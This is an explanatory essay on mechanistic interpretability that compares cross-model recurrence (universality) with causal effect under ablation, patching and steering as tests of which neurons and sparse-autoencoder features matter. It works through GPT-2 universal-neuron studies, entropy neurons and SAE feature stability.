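# Recurrence across models and causal effect as tests of whether an interpretability finding matters

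## What recurrence and causal effect each measure

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. A language model has far more parts than anyone can study, so researchers need a way to decide which ones to focus on. Two tests have become common. The first is recurrence, which much of the literature calls universality, and it measures whether the same part also appears in another model trained from scratch. The second is causal effect, which measures how much the model's output changes when a researcher removes, replaces or amplifies the part.

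A test of recurrence compares separate models that nobody has altered, while a test of causal effect compares one model with an altered copy of itself. A part of a model could therefore pass either test and fail the other.

### The parts

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. For each position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model used in much of this research, this vector has 768 entries. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a block of neurons called the MLP. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and adds a vector back, scaled by that number. The values these parts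 take on a given input are their activations.

Single neurons can be awkward units to study. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations to get round this problem. It rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

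h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_F e_F

Each e is a direction, each z is a non-negative strength, and b is a constant. On any one input, nearly all the z's are zero. A feature is one such direction together with its activation on each input. A circuit is a set of features, neurons or heads, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

### Where the universality hypothesis came from

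The question of whether different models learn the same features predates interpretability work on language models. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different seeds, which set the random starting point of training. Their accuracies were almost equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%. To test whether the networks had learned the same features, the researchers matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated with it most closely. The best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some features seemed to form reliably while others were specific to one network. Groups of units also tended to span the same small subspace in different networks, even where the individual directions inside it differed.

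Olah and colleagues generalized this into the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. It was the last of three claims they labelled speculative, and they called their own evidence anecdotal. For instance, they had seen curve detectors in four families of vision model. They thought that if the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and hope these stopped changing every year.

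*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) suggests finding important features by looking for universal ones, since whatever is common across models is likely to be more fundamental. This reasoning has some force. If a feature still appears when the accidental details of training change, such as the initial weights and often the order of the data, then those details probably did not cause it. But this only concerns the feature's origin. Concluding that the feature is important also requires assuming that training would not keep rebuilding something the model has no use for.

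Causal effect is more direct evidence than recurrence that a model uses a feature. A neuron that activates on French text might not affect anything that matters later in the network. If removing it makes the model's predictions on French text worse, the model was using it, at least on those inputs. This result doesn't show whether other models have such a neuron.

### Recurrence as a matching problem

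Reordering the neurons in a layer along with their weights does not change a network's behaviour, so neuron 12 in one model has no special relation to neuron 12 in another. Every claim of recurrence therefore depends on a rule for matching components across models.

The rule has to specify what to compare. Gurnee and colleagues ran five GPT-2 models on the same 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every pair of neurons. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared attention patterns, the tables of weights that record how much each token position draws on each earlier one. Token positions mean the same thing in every model, so the paper could compare two tables directly by cosine similarity (1 for an identical pattern, 0 for no overlap). SAEs fitted to the same model can also be compared by their directions, which are in the same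 space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) did this with cosine similarity, without using the activations.

None of these comparisons is enough to tell whether two parts do the same job. Olah and colleagues themselves noted that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly even though they are different features.

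A matching rule must also specify whether two parts may share a partner. Li and colleagues imagined two networks that cover the subspace of human faces, one with six units and the other with five. Best-match pairing allows sharing, so all six units get a reasonable partner, but one-to-one pairing matches the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. The choice does not always matter much. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced best-match with one-to-one pairing, the overlap between the two sets of matched features was 0.978 out of 1.

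The share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal above a score of 0.5 and conceded that no principled cutoff exists. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied three cutoffs to GPT-2 Small models late in training and found 11.33% of neurons universal at 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. A given score also doesn't mean the same thing on different measures. Gerasimov and colleagues accept a cosine of 0.7 between two directions as a match, while Bali and colleagues report an average of about 0.70 between attention patterns as the low point of an eight-layer model.

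Gerasimov and colleagues also measure recurrence as a rate. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in seed, took one as the anchor, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its features. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of those SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

Finally, a matching score needs a chance baseline, because the best of many thousands of candidates will look fairly good even if none is a true counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues built theirs by mixing the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, which keeps the layer's information approximately intact but scrambles the individual units. Their excess correlation is a neuron's best correlation with a real neuron in another model, minus its best correlation with a scrambled one, averaged over the other models. For directions, a rough calculation gives a baseline.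 Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine with it of about √(2 ln 16,384 / 768), or 0.16. Real activations do not spread evenly over the space, so the true chance level is probably higher, but 0.7 is well above it. A baseline for attention patterns is harder to judge. Their entries are never negative, so the cosine between two patterns is never negative either, and two heads that both put most of their weight on the first token will look alike whatever else they do. Having more candidates also raises the best score. When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer and not only its own, the scores rose slightly just because there were more heads to choose from.

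These rules all match individual components, so they test for what Gurnee and colleagues call implementation universality. Many older measures compare whole layers instead. In the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain that each of these measures ignores certain transformations. A measure that ignores rotation can score two layers as identical even when no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other.

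### What changes between the systems

"Independently trained" can describe two SAEs fitted to one model, two models of one architecture trained from different seeds, or models of different architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured all three cases with one method in *Towards Universality*. For each SAE feature from Pythia-160M, a small transformer, they found the highest activation correlation with any feature in a comparison set. The average was 0.806 when the comparison set came from new SAEs on the same Pythia model, 0.725 when it came from a Pythia model trained from another seed, and 0.681 when it came from Mamba, a language model without attention heads. Randomly constructed SAEs had less than a 1% chance of averaging above 0.196.

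The levels nest, since a comparison across architectures also involves new seeds and new SAEs. Refitting the SAE alone lowers the correlation by 0.194 from a perfect match, a new model seed lowers it by another 0.081, and a new architecture by only 0.044 more. Correlations do not strictly add and subtract, but these gaps suggest that when an SAE feature fails to appear in a second model, the cause may be the SAE. Dictionary size makes a difference too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features found a match across seeds in SAEs with 512 features, and 54.5% in SAEs with 32,768, though the larger SAEs also allowed twice as many features to be active at once.

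### Ablation and its outcome measures

Ablation means removing a component's contribution while leaving the rest of the model alone. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect as a difference:

effect = performance of the ablated model − performance of the full model

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets the output to its average over a dataset, which is less likely to give later layers values that never occurred in training. The two methods can produce very different estimates of the same component's effect.

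Performance can mean several things. Suppose a model receives "The Colosseum is in" and gives "Rome" a probability of 0.80 and "Paris" 0.05, with the remaining 0.15 spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. When a researcher zero-ablates one attention head, "Rome" falls to 0.50, "Paris" rises to 0.10, and the other tokens share 0.40 in the same proportions as before.

| Outcome measure | Full model | Head ablated | Effect |
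|---|---|---|---|
| Loss: minus the natural logarithm of the right token's probability | 0.22 | 0.69 | +0.47 |
| Perplexity: e raised to the power of the loss | 1.25 | 2.00 | +0.75 |
| Logit difference: raw score of "Rome" minus raw score of "Paris" | 2.77 | 1.61 | −1.16 |
| KL divergence: distance of the whole prediction from the full model's | 0 | 0.19 | +0.19 |
| Accuracy: whether the right token is the top guess | yes | yes | none |

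If intervening on an attention head makes a model much less confident but doesn't change its answers, accuracy shows no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against all-or-nothing measures in exploratory work for this reason: most components contribute a little, and few change an answer on their own. They trust logit difference most, but caution that it can improve merely because damage to the model has lowered the wrong answer's score. KL divergence registers every change in the prediction, including improvements and changes irrelevant to the task. Loss and perplexity, averaged over ordinary text, may hide a component that matters a great deal on rare inputs.

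A causal effect also has to be compared with a baseline, because removing any five hundred neurons will usually disturb a model somewhat. A matched random control measures that baseline by ablating the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers.

### Patching and steering

Zeroing an activation destroys everything it carried. Patching is more selective because it replaces the activation with one from another input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, explains patching with three runs of a model. The first run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the second uses "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but inserts, at one layer and one token position, the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried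 information about which landmark the prompt named. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the test does not identify components that handle only those shared features.

A component can have a large effect when patched in one direction and none when patched in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish the two directions. Inserting clean activations into a run on a corrupted prompt tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while inserting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary for it. If a component C needs correct input from both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back, because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone does not break it.

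The replacement can also be an SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream. Gerasimov and colleagues delete chosen features from this reconstruction, put the result back into the model and record the change in loss.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced a version that takes the difference between the activations on contrasting prompts and adds it during a later run. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a common form, in which researchers collect responses that show a behaviour and responses that do not, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first to get a vector v. They then replace the residual stream h at one layer with h + αv. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away.

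A steering effect is weaker evidence than an ablation effect that the model uses a direction. The researcher chooses the steering strength α and can set it higher than any value the model produces on its own, so a strong response shows only that later layers can react to the direction, not that they normally depend on it.

### Four possible outcomes

Put together, the tests sort findings into four groups.

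| | Large causal effect | Small causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Recurs** | Other training runs produce a match, and intervening on the component changes the output. Both tests select it. | Other training runs produce a match, and intervening changes the output little. Only recurrence selects it. |
| **Does not recur** | Other training runs produce no match, and intervening changes the output. Only causal effect selects it. | Other training runs produce no match, and intervening changes the output little. Neither test selects it. |

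Both scales are continuous, and researchers choose the cutoffs. A neuron with an excess correlation of 0.45 belongs in the top row under Nandan and colleagues' loosest cutoff and in the bottom row under their usual one. The choice of measure can also change the column. The head in the Colosseum example would have been in a different column if the researcher had recorded only accuracy.

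## Neurons that recur across GPT-2 models

Researchers have run both tests on GPT-2 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across models in 2024, and Nandan and colleagues removed the matching neurons a year later. Both teams used a public set of GPT-2 replications that share an architecture and training data and differ only in seed, which makes neurons more likely to recur.

### Excess correlation

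Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in different models that fire on the same inputs. Their 100 million tokens came from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For a neuron i in one model and a neuron j in another, they computed the Pearson correlation

ρ(i, j) = E[(vᵢ − μᵢ)(vⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ)

where v is a neuron's activation on a token, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over all tokens. As a formula, a neuron's excess correlation is

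excess(i) = average over other models m of [ max ρ(i, j) over neurons j in m − max ρ(i, k) over scrambled neurons k in m ]

Each scrambled neuron is a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. If the real neurons in m match neuron i no better than these mixtures do, the excess is near zero. In that case, m may hold the same information but has no particular neuron for it.

In an invented example, a neuron that fires on commas has an average correlation of 0.80 with its best partners in the other four models, while the best random mixtures average 0.25. The excess of 0.55 is above the cutoff of 0.5, so the neuron counts as universal. A second neuron's best partners also average 0.80, but its activity rises and falls with that of its whole layer. Random mixtures follow that shared activity too, so they might average 0.45, leaving an excess of 0.35. The second neuron counts as non-universal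 even though its partners are just as good, so the label doesn't mean that a neuron is missing from the other models.

In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the cutoff, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues took these low numbers as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

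### What the universal neurons do

Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. The most common type fires on one particular word or piece of a word and appears mainly in the first two layers. Some of these respond to a single letter, and 18 of the 26 letters had at least one such neuron. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as medicine. In later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a recognisable group of next tokens, such as years.

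This shows what the neurons respond to and, in the later layers, what they push the output towards, but not how much the model depends on them. Gurnee and colleagues had only indirect evidence of that. Universal neurons usually have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights probably helps lower the loss. This inference is reasonable but loose. Most of the neurons with the very largest weights responded to the token that marks the beginning of a text, and the researchers found these relatively uninteresting.

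Many universal neurons also have near-duplicates in their own model. The researchers counted 105 that respond only to the beginning-of-text token. They suggested that the duplicates might average out each other's errors, agree on common inputs but differ on rare ones, or be left over from earlier in training, when they were useful. If some are leftovers, then training repeatedly produces neurons that the finished model doesn't need, and their recurrence would overstate their importance. The researchers found few exact duplicates among the weights, which favours the first two explanations, but only an intervention can show whether a given neuron still matters.

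### Removing them

Nandan and colleagues intervened on universal neurons as a group. They took five GPT-2 Small models, recorded activations on 5 million tokens of the Pile and applied the same excess correlation measure at several points in training. The first version of their paper covers three checkpoints:

| Training steps | Share of neurons with excess correlation above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.74% |
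| 200,000 | 5.56% |
| 300,000 | 5.71% |

Most of the universal neurons had therefore appeared by the time training was a quarter done.

The second version, from November 2025, covers five checkpoints, from 80,000 steps to the end of training at 400,000, and changes the definition of a universal neuron. The first version compared one reference model with each of the other four and made a separate set of universal neurons for each pair. In the second version, a neuron's excess correlation must average more than 0.5 over all four pairs, as in Gurnee and colleagues' definition. A neuron with an excess of 0.8 in one pair and 0.3 in the other three would have entered one of the four original sets, but it fails the newer test because its average is 0.425. The change probably matters only for borderline cases, since in GPT-2 Medium a universal neuron's best correlation was on average only about 0.1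 higher in its closest model than in its most distant one.

The second version also makes a weaker claim about persistence, the chance that a neuron that is universal at one checkpoint is still universal at a later one. The first version put this at over 80%, while the second says only that most universal neurons remain universal. In the first version, persistence was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the early-middle ones. Persistence is weaker evidence than recurrence across seeds because each checkpoint continues from the previous one's weights, so a neuron could persist only because training had slowed down.

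To test causal effect, the researchers zero-ablated all universal neurons at once and measured the change in loss and the KL divergence, then did the same with non-universal neurons. In the first version, removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially at every checkpoint, while removing the non-universal ones changed them very little. The pattern held with cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6.

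They also ablated the universal neurons one layer at a time, and removing those in the first layer did far more damage than removing those in any deeper layer. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that neurons that respond to single words are concentrated in the first two layers and seem to extend the model's initial representation of each token. Every later layer works from that representation, so an error in it can spread through the rest of the network. The damage may therefore be due as much to the neurons' position in the first layer as to their universality.

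### The size of the control group

About one neuron in eighteen recurs across models, and those appear to be the ones the model needs. This looks like strong evidence that the tests of recurrence and causal effect agree, though its strength depends on how many non-universal neurons the researchers removed.

GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons, in 12 layers of 3,072. About 2,100 of them (5.71%) are universal, and about 34,800 are not. The first version describes the comparison group as "control (non-universal) neurons" in its methods and as "all non-universal neurons" in its results, but does not give the group's size.

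If the researchers did remove all of them, GPT-2 Small lost 94% of the neurons in its MLP blocks and still predicted almost as before. Those blocks hold about two thirds of the model's parameters outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), so anyone could shrink the model drastically without retraining it. That would be a bigger discovery than the one in the paper's title, but the paper presents no such finding.

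The result would be much more believable if the control sample had about 2,100 neurons, the same number as the universal group. It would then show that universal neurons matter more than an equal number of others, though not that the rest of the network contributes almost nothing. If the sample was much smaller, the comparison would show very little, because removing fewer neurons usually does less damage. Without the sample size, the finding is suggestive at best.

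### Other differences between the groups

Even with equal numbers of neurons, the two groups would differ in ways that affect an ablation, such as which layers the neurons come from. When the researchers removed all universal neurons at once, they did not report choosing non-universal ones from the same layers in the same proportions, as a matched random control would require. The layer-by-layer experiment controls for layer because both groups come from the same one, and universal neurons still had the larger effect.

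Nandan and colleagues do not report matching universal neurons to the others on firing rate or activation size. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons differ from their neighbours on both. They fire less often, and their inputs are usually negative but occasionally very positive. GPT-2's activation function turns a strongly negative input into an output near zero, so zeroing such a neuron changes almost nothing on most tokens. This should make universal neurons look less important than others, so the reported gap is more impressive.

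Their larger weights have the opposite effect. When a universal neuron fires, it tends to add a larger vector to the residual stream, and removing that vector disturbs later layers more. Comparing neurons with equal firing rates would not remove this difference in size. To separate the effect of recurrence from that of size, the control neurons would also need to add vectors of similar length.

Duplicate neurons also complicate the comparison. Suppose a model has three neurons that respond to the word "on", and any one of them is enough. All three are likely to be universal, so ablating the universal group removes every copy and the signal is lost. Ablating a random sample of non-universal neurons will usually leave some neurons with overlapping functions, which can compensate for the missing ones. The universal group would then show a larger effect even if its neurons were individually no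 more important. This is a particular concern in GPT-2 Small, which has more redundancy among its weights than GPT-2 Medium or Pythia-160M and about three times the share of universal neurons. It is the least typical of the three models for testing the link between universality and causal effect.

A large group effect also doesn't mean that most neurons in the group matter. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) searched for critical neurons by perturbing models directly. Disrupting a very small set of neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters could raise its perplexity by up to 20 orders of magnitude, and the collapse came suddenly once the whole set was disrupted. If GPT-2 Small has a similar set, a few dozen of its 2,100 universal neurons might account for nearly all the damage from disrupting the group. The average effect per neuron would then be accurate for hardly any of them.

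The neurons that respond to the beginning-of-text token might explain the result. Attention heads often put all their weight on that token, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as a way of switching a head off. Zeroing these neurons could therefore disturb many heads at once. Nobody has shown this, but ablating them separately would be an easy check.

### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons recur across models, and whether they seem to matter depends on what the researcher measures. They change how spread out the model's prediction is but mostly keep the candidate tokens in the same order. Gurnee and colleagues found the first one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. It had the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet almost no direct effect on the logits, the raw token scores.

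Entropy neurons act through the final layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation before the unembedding matrix turns it into one logit per token. An entropy neuron writes a large vector in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so the vector adds almost nothing directly to any logit. But it raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the rest of the residual stream. All the logits move closer together and the prediction becomes less certain.

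In a simplified model with three possible next tokens, the logits might be 2, 1 and 0. If removing an entropy neuron halved the standard deviation, the logits would double to 4, 2 and 0. A real neuron's effect would normally be smaller.

| Outcome measure | Full model | Neuron ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top token | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Entropy (spread of the prediction) | 0.83 | 0.44 |
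| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.16 |
| Loss if the top token is right | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Loss if the second token is right | 1.41 | 2.14 |
| Top guess | first token | first token |

The effect is clear in entropy and KL divergence but not in accuracy, which does not change. Loss falls when the model's first choice is right and rises when it is wrong. If the first choice were right about 74% of the time and the second choice were right the rest of the time, these changes would cancel and average loss would not change either.

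Gurnee and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing the neuron's activation at a range of values. Larger values sharply increased the standard deviation and the entropy, but mostly left the rank of the correct token unchanged. They compared the neuron with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding those with the largest weights. The comparison shows that the neuron is unusual, but it doesn't separate the effect of large weights from that of writing in directions the unembedding ignores. They also cautioned that setting a neuron to chosen values doesn't prove that the model normally uses it to regulate uncertainty. In some cases, a higher activation lowered the entropy.

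Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, a much wider range than five seeds of one architecture. But they matched neurons by their weights rather than their activations, looking for a large norm and little direct effect on the logits. Nobody has shown that these neurons fire on the same inputs in each model, so they recur as a type but may not pass the excess correlation test.

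Stolfo and colleagues then mean-ablated the entropy neurons on a sample of 4,000 tokens. This shifted the entropy of the predictions but barely changed the predictions themselves. They also found that entropy neurons help regulate a model's confidence on text with repeated passages, where it can predict the next token by copying what followed last time. These neurons would rank near the bottom by their effect on accuracy, but much higher by their effect on calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its rate of being right.

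The same ambiguity affects the ablation of universal neurons in GPT-2 Small. Nandan and colleagues measured loss and KL divergence, which can both change when only the model's confidence changes. A rise in either could mean that the model no longer ranks the right token first, or that it still does but has become badly calibrated. Also recording top-token accuracy in the experiment would help distinguish these cases.

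## SAE features that reappear across training seeds

In the GPT-2 neuron studies, each seed produced a new language model. SAE researchers usually keep one language model fixed and retrain only the SAE, so recurrence depends on the SAE as well as the model. The measured causal effect also depends on the SAE, because researchers remove the feature from the SAE's reconstruction, not from the model's weights.

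### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features under a strict matching rule. The rule paired features one-to-one twice, once by the encoder vectors that determine when each feature fires and once by the directions that the features add to the reconstruction. A pair counted as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

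On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features, the share was 42%. Even across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was just 0.10.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This is an average similarity, not the share of features above a cutoff, so it may be less optimistic than it sounds. If half the pairs scored 0.95 and half scored 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass a threshold of 0.7.

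The share of stable features also depends heavily on the training method. TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, while L1 SAEs, an older design, penalize the sum of the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 Small at similar sparsity. In the L1 SAEs, 81.0% of features were stable, against 52.2% in the TopK SAEs, though the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations (83.3% against 89.2%). The language model was the same, so this gap comes entirely from the SAEs.

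Recurrence requires some structure in the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply. An automatic pipeline could still write high-scoring explanations for the random model's features, so such an explanation is weaker evidence than recurrence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

### Reappearance probability

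Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and saw the same billion tokens in the same order. The estimated reappearance probability of feature i in the anchor SAE is

p̂ᵢ = (number of the other 95 SAEs with a match at a cosine of 0.7 or more) / 95

A stable feature therefore has a match in at least 91 of the other SAEs, and an unstable one in at most 4. On average, about 75% of the features in one of these SAEs have a match in another. This is much higher than the 30% for Llama, but these dictionaries are an eighth of the size and the matching rule ignores the encoder. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

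One table in the paper lists 52.2% of features as stable and 9.8% as unstable for this configuration, while another lists 44.7% and 8.0%. The first percentages correspond to about 8,550 stable features and 1,600 unstable ones. With more training, the unstable share levels off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features respond mostly to spelling. Their typical explanations describe words that start with "Tor" or contain "cran", while stable features include ones for the phrase "so as to" and for words about peace and calmness. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones.

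### Masking stable and unstable features

To find out which features matter more, Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of them:

1. They drew N stable features and 4N unstable features at random.
2. They ran held-out text through GPT-2, encoded the layer 7 residual stream with the SAE, and set the activations of one group to zero.
3. They decoded what remained and measured explained variance, which is 1 minus the reconstruction's squared error divided by the variance of the original activations.
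4. They patched the masked reconstruction into layer 7 and recorded the change in next-token loss.

They repeated this with ten random draws for each N. They also ran a version that rescaled each masked reconstruction to its original length, in case shortening the vector was itself causing the damage.

Masking 4N unstable features lowered explained variance only slightly, while masking N stable ones lowered it substantially. Next-token loss showed the same pattern. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no effect sizes in its text or tables, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

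Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that stable features carry most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction. This would be likely even if all features mattered equally, since stable features outnumber unstable ones by about five to one. The more informative result is that a stable feature matters more on average than an unstable one. The experiment leaves out the 38% of features between the two extremes, so it doesn't show whether a feature's effect rises steadily with recurrence.

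### What the four-to-one ratio controls for

Unstable features fire less often, so removing equal numbers would be unfair to them. With N = 100, the comparison looks like this:

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Features masked | 100 | 400 |
| Mean firing rate | 0.44% of tokens | 0.18% of tokens |
| Masked features active on an average token | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The unstable group has four times as many features as the stable group, which more than makes up for its features firing less often on average. In total, the unstable group is active about 1.6 times as often, and about 244 unstable features would have been enough to match the stable group's activity. Frequency alone therefore can't explain why the stable group does more damage.

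Activation size might explain part of it. Stable features more often have very large activations. Gerasimov and colleagues say their ratio roughly matches the groups' "expected active mass". The match would be exact if stable features fired about 1.64 times as strongly. But squared error grows with the square of an activation, so at that strength the stable group would still contribute about 1.6 times as much squared length to the reconstruction (0.44 × 1.64² against 0.72).

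SAE training minimizes squared error, which pushes every run to find the features with large activations. The training objective itself therefore produces some association between recurrence and explained variance. Next-token loss is better evidence because these SAEs were not trained on it. Not every comparison needs to control for activation size, though, because size is part of a feature's effect.

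Lim, Dasari and colleagues separated frequency from size more directly in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and tried to use statistics from a single run to predict which features were stable. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a random stable feature scores higher than a random unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5.

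| Statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the ten nearest features in the same SAE | 0.816 |
| Added reconstruction error when the feature is removed, counting only tokens where it fires | 0.802 |
| Mean activation when the feature fires | 0.780 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |

The link between recurrence and reconstruction remains after controlling for frequency. But activation size alone predicts recurrence almost as well, and removing the reconstruction statistic from a classifier that used all six statistics lowered its score by only 0.002. Recurrent features may matter more for reconstruction largely because their activations are larger.

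### When the most damaging features don't recur

An average over random groups can hide a few unusual features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removed features one at a time and ranked them by how much this increased next-token loss. In their GPT-2 SAEs, only 5.5% of the top 50 features had a match in another seed, compared with 46.6% of the whole dictionary, so the features with the largest effects were almost entirely different from those that recurred.

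They trace the reversal to massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few token positions, especially the first. These put about 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations along a single direction. One feature could represent that direction, but so could several features that each point partly along it, if their other components cancel. TopK training doesn't penalize large activations, so it doesn't favor the single feature, and different seeds produce different combinations.

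Suppose the SAE has to reconstruct a vector of length 1 from two features, each 80° away from it on opposite sides. Each feature needs an activation of 2.88, and their sideways components cancel. Removing both leaves a squared error of 1, but removing only one leaves a squared error of 8.3 because the other's sideways component is no longer cancelled. This large effect comes from how the SAE split up the vector, so it is weak evidence about whether GPT-2 relies on the removed feature's direction.

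Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the component of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, this reproduced 97.5% of the total effect. They also ranked the features differently, without retraining the SAEs. In a ten-seed replication, ignoring the loss at the first token position raised the proportion of top-50 features shared across seeds from 5.5% to 70%. In the original SAEs, excluding the 2.3% of features most aligned with the dominant direction raised it to 77.5%, but the average effect of the selected features fell from 0.097 to 0.013.

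After either correction, the features with the largest effects recur more often than the rest. This also holds without correction in two Gemma 2 models, where one direction is less dominant. In those models, 87% and 92% of the 50 features with the largest effects recur, compared with 58% of all features. Recurrence predicts causal effect much less well further down the ranking. Across all features, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model before correction.

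Gerasimov and colleagues probably avoided this problem. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs explained 99.6% of the variance, nearly all of it along the dominant direction. The earlier study's score of 89.2% therefore suggests that Gerasimov and colleagues excluded massive activations or scaled them down, though neither paper reports a check of this.

### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

A feature can also fail to recur because several sets of directions can describe the same region of activation space equally well. The three edges that meet at a corner of a room can serve as axes for locating any point in it, but a second set of axes, tilted relative to the first, would work just as well. If the room were a cube and one of the tilted axes ran from one corner to the opposite corner, its cosine with each original axis would be only 0.58, so it would fail the matching test even though both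 sets describe the same room.

Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence that unstable features are ambiguous in this way. The unstable features' directions effectively span about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable features account for a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main dimensions do. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one SAE works nearly as well on another.

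A random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space would capture about 65% of the squared length of any set of directions, so a high overlap needs comparing with that baseline. Delisle and Tan compared a related group, features that lean towards the dominant direction, with random subspaces. In GPT-2, the subspaces from different seeds had an agreement score of 0.68, against 0.59 for random subspaces. In Pythia-6.9B, where the group spans a much smaller part of the space, the score was 0.27, against 0.03 for random subspaces. The shared structure looks real, but chance would produce much of the raw overlap in GPT-2.

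Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether ambiguity alone could make features unstable by building artificial data with known features. They used 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 spread freely and 20 confined to one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight directions. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 free directions almost every time, while features for the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. The SAEs still agreed on the plane more than chance would predict.

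Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this result. Two directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 if they are within 45.6° of each other, so 20 directions scattered around it would almost always include a match. Either the SAEs placed very few features in the plane, or those features also included components outside it that varied with the seed. Rotation is a more plausible explanation in GPT-2, because 1,600 directions are far too few to cover a space of 500 dimensions. The synthetic test shows that low-dimensional structure can cause instability, but as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

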